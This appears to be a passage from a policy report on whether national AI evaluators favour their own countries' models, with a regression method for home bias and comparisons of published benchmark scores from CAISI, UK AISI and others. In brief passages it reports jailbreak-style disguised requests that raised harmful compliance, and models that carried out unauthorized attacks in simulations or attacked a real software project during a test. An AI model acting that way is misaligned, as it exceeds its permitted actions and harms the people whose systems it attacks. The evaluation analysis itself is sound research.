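Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organization that describes itself as an independent social enterprise, reached a similar conclusion about safeguards. In the 2025 report from its monitoring platform, the only model families that consistently scored above 80 for safeguards were Claude and GPT, both American.

Concordia has no formal place in the government, but it wrote the risk framework behind Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests together with the laboratory. The two organizations therefore probably think about risk in similar ways, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated organizations would be. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) has five authors from Concordia and three from Z.ai, the company that makes the GLM models. Working with a developer can improve safety, but Concordia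 also rates models, so an unusually good score for GLM would now deserve a little more skepticism. The 2025 result came before this framework and didn't favor GLM.

Dongbi Data, a Chinese company, and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, a public university, produced another ranking. They tested 38 Chinese and foreign models on 313 dangerous questions about science and technology, according to China Science Daily's *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布* (2026). The models complied 7.6% of the time when the testers asked directly, and 53.8% of the time when the testers disguised a request as a harmless scenario and added examples. Of the 38 models, 21 refused fewer than half of the disguised requests.

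This study's design is promising for measuring bias because it ranks the models and also compares domestic with foreign ones. The newspaper reports systematic differences between groups of models but not which country's models were safer. The study's reliability scores depend partly on comparing answers with scientific literature from Dongbi's own database. If that literature covers Chinese research better than foreign research, a correct answer that relies on foreign sources could lose points.

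Neutral evaluators are scarce in China because the state funds so much of its research. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers more than twenty models. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others work at a Beijing institute for AI safety. Having a public employer doesn't mean that officials influence a researcher's scores, and American university researchers often depend on government grants too. It is more useful to ask who chooses the models, who can stop publication and who benefits from a good result.

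### Official exams as benchmarks

A Chinese benchmark can favor Chinese models even if the grading is fair. C-Eval, which university researchers released in 2023, has nearly 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects, from middle school to professional exams. At least five subjects are political, and the correct answer in them is the one Chinese students are expected to give. These subjects are Marxism, Mao Zedong Thought, ideological and moral cultivation, and politics at two school levels.

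An American model can lose points on such a question because it doesn't know the official answer, or because it knows the answer but gives a different one. Developers in China have good reason to train their models on this material, since students and civil servants use it. A Chinese school choosing a tutoring program would rightly want a model that knows the syllabus, but a score on these questions is misleading as a measure of general intelligence.

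The effect on the overall C-Eval score is small. If bias lowered an American model's score by 20 points in all five political subjects, its average over the 52 subjects would fall by only about two points. That could reverse the order of two closely matched models but not hide a large difference in quality. When C-Eval came out, GPT-4 had the best average and was the only model above 60%, even with the political questions included.

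Benchmarks that test only values leave more room for bias. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University built Flames, which tests in Chinese whether a model's answers fit certain values. An American model that politely disagrees with an official position might fail many of its questions, and removing five subjects wouldn't solve the problem. Testers could instead have people from several countries mark the same answers and report how often the markers disagree. In mid-2025, ChinAI found that the Flames leaderboard still showed the results from December 2023.

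### Why unflattering results can still hide favoritism

A tester with a home bias can still rank domestic models last. If Chinese models really used malicious code 85% of the time after the safety reminder and the laboratory reported 75%, they would still look much worse than the American models despite a ten-point bias in their favor. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published ranking can't rule it out.

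Safety testers may also have reasons to be hard on domestic models. CAICT can use alarming results to argue for stricter standards and more testing, and a laboratory that studies AI risk gets more attention when it finds risks. We therefore can't infer much from their tests about how a Chinese institute would behave if a large export contract depended on the result. CAISI gave DeepSeek harsh scores and the Shanghai laboratory gave Chinese models harsh scores, but their incentives differ.

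The evidence counts strongly against the idea that state-backed Chinese testers always rank Chinese models first. It can't show whether they have a smaller bias, because the Shanghai laboratory and CAISI have mostly used different tests on different models. Both have used Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges. If each ran it on the same few Chinese, American and French models and published every score, outsiders could see whether they disagree about all the models or mainly about those from their own countries.

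## A statistical test for home bias among AI evaluators

If CAISI and Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the same benchmark on the same models, a short regression could help separate their favoritism from real differences between the models. It resembles the regressions for credit ratings and ski jumps, with an extra term for rivals:

score = quality + severity + β × home + ρ × rival + error

Each score belongs to one evaluator, one model and one benchmark. Quality is how well the model really does on that benchmark, and it's the same whoever runs the test. Severity is the number of points an evaluator adds to or subtracts from every model's score on that benchmark, for example by allowing more or less time. "Home" is 1 if the evaluator and the model come from the same country, and "rival" is 1 if they come from rival countries. Each is 0 otherwise.

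β is the home bias in points, and ρ is a negative number if there is a rival penalty. The error covers luck and any quirk of the set-up that affects one model but not the others.

The regression cannot show whether home bias is deliberate. If an American institute innocently picked an agent program that suits American models, β would rise just as it would if the institute had cheated.

### Which scores the test needs

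One evaluator's scores aren't enough to separate home bias from real differences in quality. If CAISI gives an American model 80 and a Chinese model 60, the gap could reflect a 20-point difference in quality, or a 10-point difference plus 10 points of bias. A second evaluator has to score the same models, because subtracting one evaluator's score for each model from the other's cancels out the model's quality.

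Two evaluators from rival countries still aren't enough. In the invented example at the start, the evaluators from North and South disagreed about the southern model by 20 points after allowing for severity, and nobody could tell which of them was responsible. The table adds a neutral evaluator from a fourth country, West, who scores every model two points too high.

| | Northern model | Southern model | Eastern model |
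|---|---|---|---|
| Northern evaluator | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Southern evaluator | 75 | 75 | 65 |
| Western evaluator | 82 | 72 | 72 |
| Northern minus western | −2 | −12 | −2 |
| Southern minus western | −7 | +3 | −7 |

The eastern model is neither home nor rival for any evaluator, so its scores differ only because some evaluators are more severe than others. On that model, the northern evaluator is two points harsher than the western one. It is also two points harsher on its own model, so its β is zero, but it is 12 points harsher on the southern model, so its ρ is −10. The southern evaluator is generally seven points harsher than the western one but three points more generous to its own model, so its β is 10 and its ρ is zero.

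Both the neutral evaluator and the third-country model are necessary. Without the eastern model, the northern evaluator's gaps of −2 and −12 could mean that it is harsh by two points and penalizes the South by ten, or equally that it is harsh by 12 points and favors the North by ten. The data would then give only the difference β − ρ (the home bias plus the size of the rival penalty), which is ten points here. That combined bias is all anyone can currently estimate for CAISI, because its published comparisons include no third-country models.

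Even with the right evaluators and models, a model's country of origin can be confounded with other factors. CAISI hosts the Chinese models itself but not the closed American ones, so a fault in its servers would look like bias against China. American open-weight models help separate hosting effects from national bias, and a larger study could include a hosting term in its regression.

### CAISI and Vals AI on SWE-bench Verified

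The following comparison with published scores illustrates the method but does not measure CAISI's bias. *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the private testing company Vals AI, has scores for many of the models that CAISI tested on this benchmark of software problems. Vals AI ran nearly all of them with the same minimal agent program, which gives a model only a command line.

CAISI's and Vals AI's scores must be for exactly the same version of a model. Vals AI lists a "DeepSeek V4" at 77.4%, presumably the V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in April, and an August update called V4 Pro 0813 at 96.4%. Using the August score by mistake would increase the gap with CAISI's score from 3.8 points to 22.8. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's Mythos Preview because Vals AI doesn't list it.

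The table combines the scores that CAISI published in May 2026 with those from its July assessment of GLM-5.2. CAISI rounded the May scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini to whole numbers.

| Model | CAISI | Vals AI | CAISI minus Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (US) | 81.0 | 82.6 | −1.6 |
| Opus 4.8 (US) | 87.1 | 88.6 | −1.5 |
| Opus 4.6 (US) | 79 | 78.2 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (US) | 73 | 73.0 | 0.0 |
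| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | 73.6 | 77.4 | −3.8 |
| GLM-5.2 (China) | 75.3 | 82.8 | −7.5 |

American average: (−1.6 − 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.0) / 4 ≈ −0.6

Chinese average: (−3.8 − 7.5) / 2 ≈ −5.7

Estimated β − ρ: −0.6 − (−5.7) = 5.1 points

Compared with Vals AI, CAISI's scores therefore favored the American models over the Chinese ones by about five points. That is enough to change a ranking. CAISI put GPT-5.5 almost six points ahead of GLM-5.2, while Vals AI put GLM-5.2 ahead by 0.2 points.

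CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in system prompts, agent programs and token budgets. The subtraction removes this kind of general severity. CAISI's scores for the American models were also barely lower than Vals AI's, so general severity can't account for the five points.

The two Chinese models have the lowest differences of the six, which might be due to chance. There are 15 ways to pick two models out of six, so if country made no difference, these two would have the lowest differences one time in 15. That result is suggestive but falls short of the usual standard of one in 20.

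The set-ups also differed in ways that could produce the gap without any bias. CAISI ran the models at their highest reasoning levels, while Vals AI says it used each provider's default configuration apart from the token limit. If the default reasoning level lowers the American models' scores more than the Chinese models', CAISI's results will seem to favor the American models by comparison.

The agent program matters even more. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, switching the program changes the score on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On Vals AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 82.6% with the minimal program but 76.4% with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the table used the Codex score, CAISI would appear to favor GPT-5.5 by 4.6 points.

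Token budgets are a less convincing explanation. In May, CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens per task, which may have cut off models that needed more. At Vals AI, GLM-5.2 used 1.54 million tokens per task, Opus 4.8 used 1.61 million and GPT-5.4 mini used 1.76 million. A tight budget should have lowered all three models' scores at CAISI, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 mini lost little or nothing. The two testers count tokens differently, so this isn't conclusive.

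As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI didn't run an agent test when it checked its GLM-5.2 servers, so it could have missed a problem with the model's tool use.

Differences between the testers' task sets are probably harmless. CAISI used 489 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and Vals AI used all of them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that leaving out 16 tasks changed GPT-5 mini's score by only 0.1 points. Changes to the test software can matter much more. Epoch AI's scores rose significantly after it upgraded its agent program, test environments and token limits in February 2026, so a comparison that mixes its older and newer scores would be misleading.

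This kind of estimate is fragile, as an older set of scores shows. Three models from CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also appear on Vals AI's leaderboard.

| Model | CAISI | Vals AI | CAISI minus Vals AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (US) | 63.0 | 69.0 | −6.0 |
| gpt-oss (US) | 42.6 | 33.6 | +9.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (China) | 56.2 | 60.2 | −4.0 |

The American average is +1.5, which gives a combined bias of 5.5 points, almost the same as in 2026. But the American average depends entirely on gpt-oss. Without that model, CAISI was two points harsher on the American side. Gpt-oss has three reasoning levels, and a different choice of level could easily explain its nine-point difference. DeepSeek V3.1 can't be added to the Chinese side because Vals AI only lists its successor, V3.2.

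An outsider could test most of these explanations for a few hundred dollars. Running GLM-5.2 cost Vals AI $0.71 per task, or about $355 for the whole benchmark. The model, the benchmark and both agent programs are public, so the tester could run GLM-5.2 with CAISI's program and then with Vals AI's, on the same server. If the score moved from about 75% to about 83%, the agent program would be the cause. CAISI's set-up would still disadvantage GLM-5.2, but the disadvantage would have an ordinary explanation and be easy to fix.

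### A smaller gap on GPQA-Diamond

GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, doesn't use an agent program, so the tester has fewer choices to make. Epoch AI published its own GPQA-Diamond scores next to those reported by developers. Two of the models it tested match CAISI's 2025 results.

| Model | CAISI | Epoch AI | Developer | CAISI minus Epoch AI | CAISI minus developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
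| GPT-5 (US) | 86.9 | 84.5 | 85.7 | +2.4 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 (China) | 72.6 | 71.7 | 71.5 | +0.9 | +1.1 |

CAISI's results favored the American model by 1.5 points more than Epoch AI's did. The test has only 198 questions, so 1.5 points is about three questions. Epoch AI's standard errors (the typical size of the error due to chance) are 2.2 points for GPT-5 and 3.2 for R1, so chance could easily explain the difference. CAISI also scored both models about a point higher than their own developers did, which makes a large bias against DeepSeek on this test unlikely.

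Developers' scores belong in a separate column because a company has its own reasons to overstate its model's performance. On GPQA-Diamond, though, they seem reliable. Epoch AI compared reported scores for eight models with its own and found that none differed significantly. The five American companies' scores were 1.6 points higher than Epoch AI's on average, and the two Chinese companies' scores were 0.1 points higher. The eighth model was from the French company Mistral, which hadn't reported a score, so Epoch AI used one from another tester that Mistral endorsed.

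GLM-5.2 can't go in the table because its outside score comes from Artificial Analysis, which may be stricter than Epoch AI, the outside tester for GPT-5. CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2, and Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives 89%. The difference is 2.4 points, the same as for GPT-5. An Artificial Analysis score, with the same settings, for an American model that CAISI has also tested would make the GLM-5.2 figure usable.

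Both benchmarks are becoming too easy to reveal home bias. Vals AI has stopped running them on new models because the best score is now 97% on SWE-bench Verified and, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), about 95% on GPQA-Diamond. An evaluator can't add five points to a score of 97%. Using odds instead of percentages helps a little. In the 2026 comparison on SWE-bench Verified, the odds of success were about 5% lower in CAISI's results than in Vals AI's for the American models and 28% lower for the Chinese ones, so the percentage scale doesn't cause the pattern there.

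Memorization, another well-known flaw of SWE-bench Verified, matters less here. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce original human-written fixes, probably because they were in the training data. This makes the benchmark a poor measure of skill, but memorization helps a model no matter who runs the test, so its effect mostly disappears when one tester's score is subtracted from another's.

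### How large a bias the test can detect

Suppose that the differences between two evaluators' scores typically vary by 3 points from model to model (a standard deviation of 3) for reasons unrelated to country, and that there are four American and four Chinese models. The standard error of the estimated bias is then:

3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 2.1 points

For a result to count as statistically significant, it usually has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 4.2 points. But if the true bias were exactly 4.2 points, bad luck would push the estimate below that line half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias, it needs to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

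(1.96 + 0.84) × 2.1 ≈ 6 points

That calculation assumes we know the spread of 3 points beforehand. If we have to estimate it from the same eight models, the figure is closer to 7. The table shows the smallest bias the test would probably detect with more or fewer models, and with a much larger spread.

| Models from each country | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.4 | 28 |
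| 4 | 5.9 | 20 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 14 |
| 16 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 7 |

A spread of 3 points is realistic when the set-ups are similar. The spread was only 1.2 points among the four American models in the 2026 comparison, but 8 among the three models in the older one. It can be far larger on difficult agent tests. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reports that DeepSeek claimed 87.9% for its August model on *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a set of tasks that a model solves through a command line, while Vals AI measured about 55%. DeepSeek used its own agent program. If gaps of that size are common, a test with four models from each side has practically no chance of finding a realistic bias.

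The 2026 comparison had only two Chinese models. With a spread of 3 points, the standard error is 2.6, so the estimate of 5.1 points is compatible with any true value from about zero to ten. A tester who reported "no significant bias" from such data would be technically correct, but readers might conclude that there was no bias, so it's better to publish the range.

At the rate of progress that CAISI estimated in May, a model at DeepSeek V4 Pro's level would gain about 6 points on SWE-bench Verified in a month. A 6-point bias, the smallest the test could detect, would therefore add roughly a month to V4's reported lag of eight months if it affected every benchmark equally. That would matter little to an official who wants to know whether China is ahead, but it could matter a lot to a company choosing between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

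Adding benchmarks helps less than adding models. If a badly configured server lowers GLM-5.2's score on one agent test, it will probably lower the score on the next one too, so nine benchmarks don't provide nine independent pieces of evidence. Repeating the same test doesn't correct for the server either, because it only averages out random variation. Epoch AI found such variation when it ran gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80% across various prompts and settings, and scores varied about as much when Epoch changed nothing.

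There are enough models for a much stronger test. Vals AI's leaderboard includes about 30 Chinese models. Costs on the leaderboard ranged from one cent to $4 per task. If the average were $1, CAISI could run 16 models from each country on all 500 tasks for $16,000, a tiny fraction of its annual appropriation.

### Independent testers as controls

Vals AI, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis are useful controls for a government institute because they don't report to a cabinet secretary. But all three are based in the United States, so they aren't neutral between American and Chinese models. Comparing CAISI's scores with Vals AI's shows only how much more CAISI favors American models than Vals AI does. If Vals AI had a combined bias of three points and CAISI had one of eight, the comparison would show a difference of five.

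There's no particular sign that Vals AI is biased. As of September 2026, it ranked a DeepSeek model second, 0.6 points behind the leader. But private testers, like public ones, could introduce bias by, for example, spending more effort on fixing errors with American models.

Shared software is another reason for caution. Epoch AI runs its tests with UK AISI's software, Inspect, and CAISI's agents run on Inspect too. If Inspect handled a Chinese model's tool calls badly, the model would score too low with both testers, and comparing their scores would not reveal the fault. An outside tester with different software is a better control for such faults, but its scores will also differ more for reasons unrelated to national bias.

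Private testers can also be wrong about Chinese models in particular. Epoch AI found that outside hosting companies cause the largest errors, that open-weight models are affected most, and that new models are affected more than established ones. A tester who rushes to score a new Chinese release through one of these companies could easily publish a score that is too low. CAISI avoids this by hosting the models itself, so it may be more accurate than the control on some Chinese models.

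One way to deal with all this is to run the regression on pairs of private testers first. If Vals AI and Artificial Analysis also differ by five points in how they treat American and Chinese models, then a five-point gap between CAISI and Vals AI is not unusual. If private testers normally agree to within a point, the same gap would be much more suspicious.

Of the data still missing, results for third-country models would be the cheapest to get. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 66.4% at Vals AI, close to GPT-5, and running it cost about $2,000. If CAISI ran it too, the difference between the two scores would show how severely CAISI scores a model that is neither American nor Chinese. Command A, from the Canadian company Cohere, would be less useful because it solved only 7.8% of the tasks, so even a severe evaluator couldn't score it much lower.

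### Bias outside the scores

The regression does not test for bias in how an evaluator chooses benchmarks and models or in what it writes about the results, so an evaluator could mislead its readers even if its β and ρ were exactly zero.

Outsiders can check the choice of benchmarks by recalculating the gap with each one left out. On the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May evaluation, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 14 points. Leaving out the hacking challenges reduces the lead to 11, and leaving out one of the mathematics tests raises it to 16. No single benchmark accounts for the lead, though the three hardest together account for most of it. Outsiders can also compare the result with an index that somebody else designed, such as Epoch AI's, which gave a lag close to CAISI's. Neither check would reveal a bias that American testers share.

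The choice of models can bias the result just as much. On Vals AI's leaderboard from September, Claude Opus 5 leads DeepSeek's August model by 0.6 points and the April version by almost 20. Both comparisons are accurate, so a tester could inflate the American lead just by continuing to use the older DeepSeek model. Testers can prevent this by following a fixed rule, such as including the newest model from each of the ten most used developers on a set date. Outsiders can also apply several reasonable selection rules to a full leaderboard and see whether the tester's own selection gives an unusually large gap.

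Bias in wording is harder to measure, but some simple checks can help. CAISI's table of results for GLM-5.2 highlights the best model on each benchmark, and the best model is American on all nine. On four of them, GPQA-Diamond and the three mathematics tests, the winner's lead over GLM-5.2 is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 98.7% on the mathematics test SMT 2025, and GLM-5.2 scored 97.8%. It would be fairer to report five wins and four ties. Before testing, CAISI could decide how large a lead must be for it to highlight a winner or write that one model "lags" another.

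Another check is to swap the countries in a sentence and ask whether the tester would still have published it. If a Chinese model had beaten the best American one by 0.9 points on a single mathematics test, CAISI probably wouldn't have highlighted that as a Chinese win without comment. It's also hard to imagine CAISI issuing a press release in which the Commerce Secretary announces that Chinese AI dominates, whatever the scores.

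### Taiwan and other third countries

Third-country governments could serve as the neutral evaluators that the regression needs, but so far they haven't. In November 2025, Taiwan's National Security Bureau, an intelligence agency, published a review of five Chinese chatbots, including DeepSeek's. The bureau warned that the apps collected too much personal data and that their answers followed Beijing's position on Taiwan.

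The review covered only Chinese products, so it can't show whether the bureau would have treated an American chatbot more leniently. Some of its findings concern the apps rather than the models behind them, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's results for downloaded weights. A more useful review would ask American, Chinese and French models the same questions and publish every score.

Taiwan isn't neutral either. China claims the island as its territory, the United States is its main arms supplier, and Taiwan's government has funded its own language model, TAIDE. However, Taiwanese testers read Chinese and know Beijing's talking points well, so they may notice a slant that a Brazilian or Swiss tester would miss. An evaluator with a grievance can still be right, so Taiwan's findings are worth checking against the models' actual answers, but they can't serve as the unbiased baseline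 for measuring other evaluators' bias.

Other countries have milder versions of the same problem. Estonia and Britain, for example, are American allies. A French institute might be fair to American and Chinese models, but it would have a national stake in any comparison that included Mistral, a French company. A country that depends on Chinese investment may hesitate to publish embarrassing results about a Chinese company, and one that wants American chips may hesitate to embarrass an American company.

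Alliances may matter less than they seem to. Fuchs and Gehring found that language mattered more in credit ratings. If AI testers are similar, an Indonesian institute whose engineers work in English and use American models every day could still lean toward those models without any political motive.

It's better to test whether a third country is neutral than to assume it. Two third countries with opposite ties, one closer to Washington and one closer to Beijing, could score the same American and Chinese models. If the difference between the two countries' scores is about the same for American models as for Chinese ones, politics probably isn't affecting either country's scores much, although both could share a slant from using the same tools. If the difference is larger for one group of models, the average of the two countries' scores may still be a better baseline than either score alone,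 but only if the countries lean by similar amounts. With four models from each country and a spread of 3 points, this test misses most leanings smaller than about 6 points, so a candidate for neutral evaluator would need to score many more models before anyone could rely on the result.

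## Joint testing by allied governments

A mixed panel, in which evaluators from several countries score the same models, could supply most of the data the regression needs. The closest thing to one so far is the British and American institutes' joint test of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. The institutes published their results a week later in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

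The governments tested only hacking ability. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 known flaws in a browser component and measures how far a model gets toward a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American ExploitBench average in the table comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

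| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Full exploits in 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Steps reached in the network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

ExploitBench has only 41 tasks, so chance affects the scores. If it recorded only passes and failures, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 10 points, and K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 could easily be due to chance. The real uncertainty is smaller because the benchmark gives partial credit. The American lead of 44 points is far too large to be due to chance.

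K3's overall hacking score, which CAISI plotted on a chart of American and Chinese models over time, comes from ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores draw on more tasks and more kinds of hacking. The two institutes disclose this and give K3 a wider margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for K3 possibly being unusually bad at this one kind of task.

In CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, the analyst Chris McGuire says the joint test puts K3 about six months behind American models in hacking. The institutes give no figure in months in their text, so McGuire may have read it off the chart. The ExploitBench scores imply a similar lag. The leading American models had about 6.7 times K3's odds of success, a gap of 330 points on CAISI's scale, or just under six months at the rate of progress CAISI estimated in May. That rate is for general ability, so the lag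 would be shorter if hacking ability has been rising faster.

### What the second institute added

The institutes don't say which of them ran which test. Each may have run the one it knew, since UK AISI built "The Last Ones", CAISI had already used ExploitBench on GLM-5.2, and the charts credit CAISI and NIST. If so, K3 has only one evaluator's score on each test, and the joint publication reports two separate tests rather than the work of a mixed panel.

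The British test is still some evidence against the suspicion that CAISI picks benchmarks on which American models do well, because CAISI didn't design it and K3 trailed by a wide margin.

Other weaknesses of CAISI's earlier work remain. The institutes ran only a few tests because of what they call "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Moonshot hadn't released the weights yet, so the institutes probably had to use somebody else's servers, whose owner could see every task they ran. That would be a good reason to hold back secret tests. UK AISI planned a fuller test once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but UK AISI's blog listed no follow-up by late November.

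As in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the closed American models ran with their system-level safeguards switched off. The institutes report that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, but they give no comparable result for the American models with safeguards on.

They also don't name the leading American models, which is harder to justify. Outsiders can't compare the scores with another tester's, or see whether the average would fall if it included one more model. UK AISI names every model in its own analysis of open-weight models from the same month, so secrecy doesn't seem necessary.

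UK AISI summed up the result in one sentence on its blog, saying that K3 trails the leading American closed models in hacking. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited only CAISI. He wrote, accurately, that K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", but he attributed the lead to America's having the greatest innovators in the world, which no hacking test can show. He did not mention that the results were preliminary or that K3 had beaten GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Still, his statement was much milder than the one about DeepSeek in 2025.

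Joint testing may also have narrowed what the evaluations cover. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of Congress, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing results on how Chinese models manipulate content. The K3 report has no political questions. An ally might be reluctant to put its name to a list of talking points that American officials wrote, but CAISI may simply have changed its priorities.

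### How neutral Britain is

This comparison included no British models, so UK AISI had no domestic entry to favor. Its separate analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is therefore a better check on CAISI than the joint report. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short hacking tasks of its own, as well as on the simulated network.

On UK AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability with that of Opus 4.6. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. If CAISI had exaggerated the American lead in hacking, a fairer British tester should have found a smaller lead, but UK AISI found one that was the same or larger.

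UK AISI puts the overall gap at four to seven months, which slightly understates how far DeepSeek is behind. V4 Pro matched a five-month-old model on the short tasks, but on the network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best models at hacking.

The British analysis also includes a cost comparison very favorable to China. V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task at DeepSeek's list prices and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, counting only tasks that both models always solved. CAISI found a much smaller difference in May because it compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model. Both comparisons are legitimate, but either one alone would give readers a very different idea of how DeepSeek's prices compare with those of American models.

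Two allied testers can agree because they share a bias, and UK AISI admits to one possible slant. It says its set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models because it didn't adjust the tests to bring out their best performance. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so this would look like a bias against China. CAISI could easily have the same problem, since the two institutes jointly tested American models before release as early as 2024 and use the same testing software, Inspect. They also share a language with each other and with the American developers, which may matter more than the alliance, as it did in credit ratings.

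UK AISI also depends on American companies for access, through voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. An institute that needs an early or unfiltered version of a company's next model has a reason not to annoy that company. There is little sign so far that this has made UK AISI timid. UK AISI (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test.

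### The International Network's exercises

A larger group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has been comparing test methods since November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China isn't a member. The group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

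In the first exercise, three institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model from the American company Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

| | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
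| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and logs to find out why Singapore's first GSM8K score was so low. The causes were a limit on how much the model could write while reasoning and differences in how the software picked the final answer out of the text. Together they lowered the score by more than six points, though neither had anything to do with politics.

On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the wording affected the score. The American team let the model reason before answering, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving the prompt. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's, almost twice the gap between CAISI and Vals AI in their treatment of American and Chinese models.

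The American institute scored the American model higher than the other evaluators did on both tests, but the exercise included only one model, so this isn't evidence of home bias.

The second exercise tested Mistral Large, a French model, and Google's Gemma 2. The results are in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which the network presented in Paris. Members translated questions about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks into ten languages, including Mandarin. Singapore ran the tests in every language, and each member checked the answers in the languages it knew best. Britain ran the hacking tests on Mistral Large, using Cybench and a benchmark that France wrote.

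This division of labor saved time but prevented the network from measuring home bias. The reviewers found that people could reasonably disagree about an answer even in the same language and with detailed grading instructions. They also found errors by the model graders, particularly in Telugu and Farsi.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from every member except the United States. One part, led by Singapore, tested agents on about 1,500 tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two model graders gave different marks from human markers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were usually more lenient. Error rates that high could conceal a national bias, though the exercise didn't test for one.

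In the other part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open models while varying one setting at a time. Doubling the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million made almost no difference. Raising the randomness of the output lowered one model's accuracy and barely affected the other's, so testing both models with the same settings can still favor one of them. The models also ran into software faults on 13–40% of the tasks they failed.

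The participants labeled the models A to F in the published results, so outsiders can't check the results for favoritism, just as they can't check CAICT's, which also leave the models unnamed. The testers presumably knew which models they were scoring.

The network finished its first good-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose benchmarks, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's full ability, and keep logs. In a companion paper, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their purpose and methods and withhold only dangerous material, such as jailbreaks and weapons questions. By that standard, the K3 report should have named the American models.

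Agreeing on settings makes real favoritism easier to detect. With four models from each country, reducing the spread of differences unrelated to bias from 3 points to 1 would lower the smallest detectable bias from about 6 points to 2. But evaluators who share settings also share any faults in them. The network used two testing programs in its first exercise but only Inspect for the hacking tests in the second, which was faster but raised the risk of a shared fault.

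China has founded its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. It started in July 2026 with 29 countries but no major Western democracy, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). If each group tests models only among its own members, both could develop good common methods without discovering how their results differ from the other group's.

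### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

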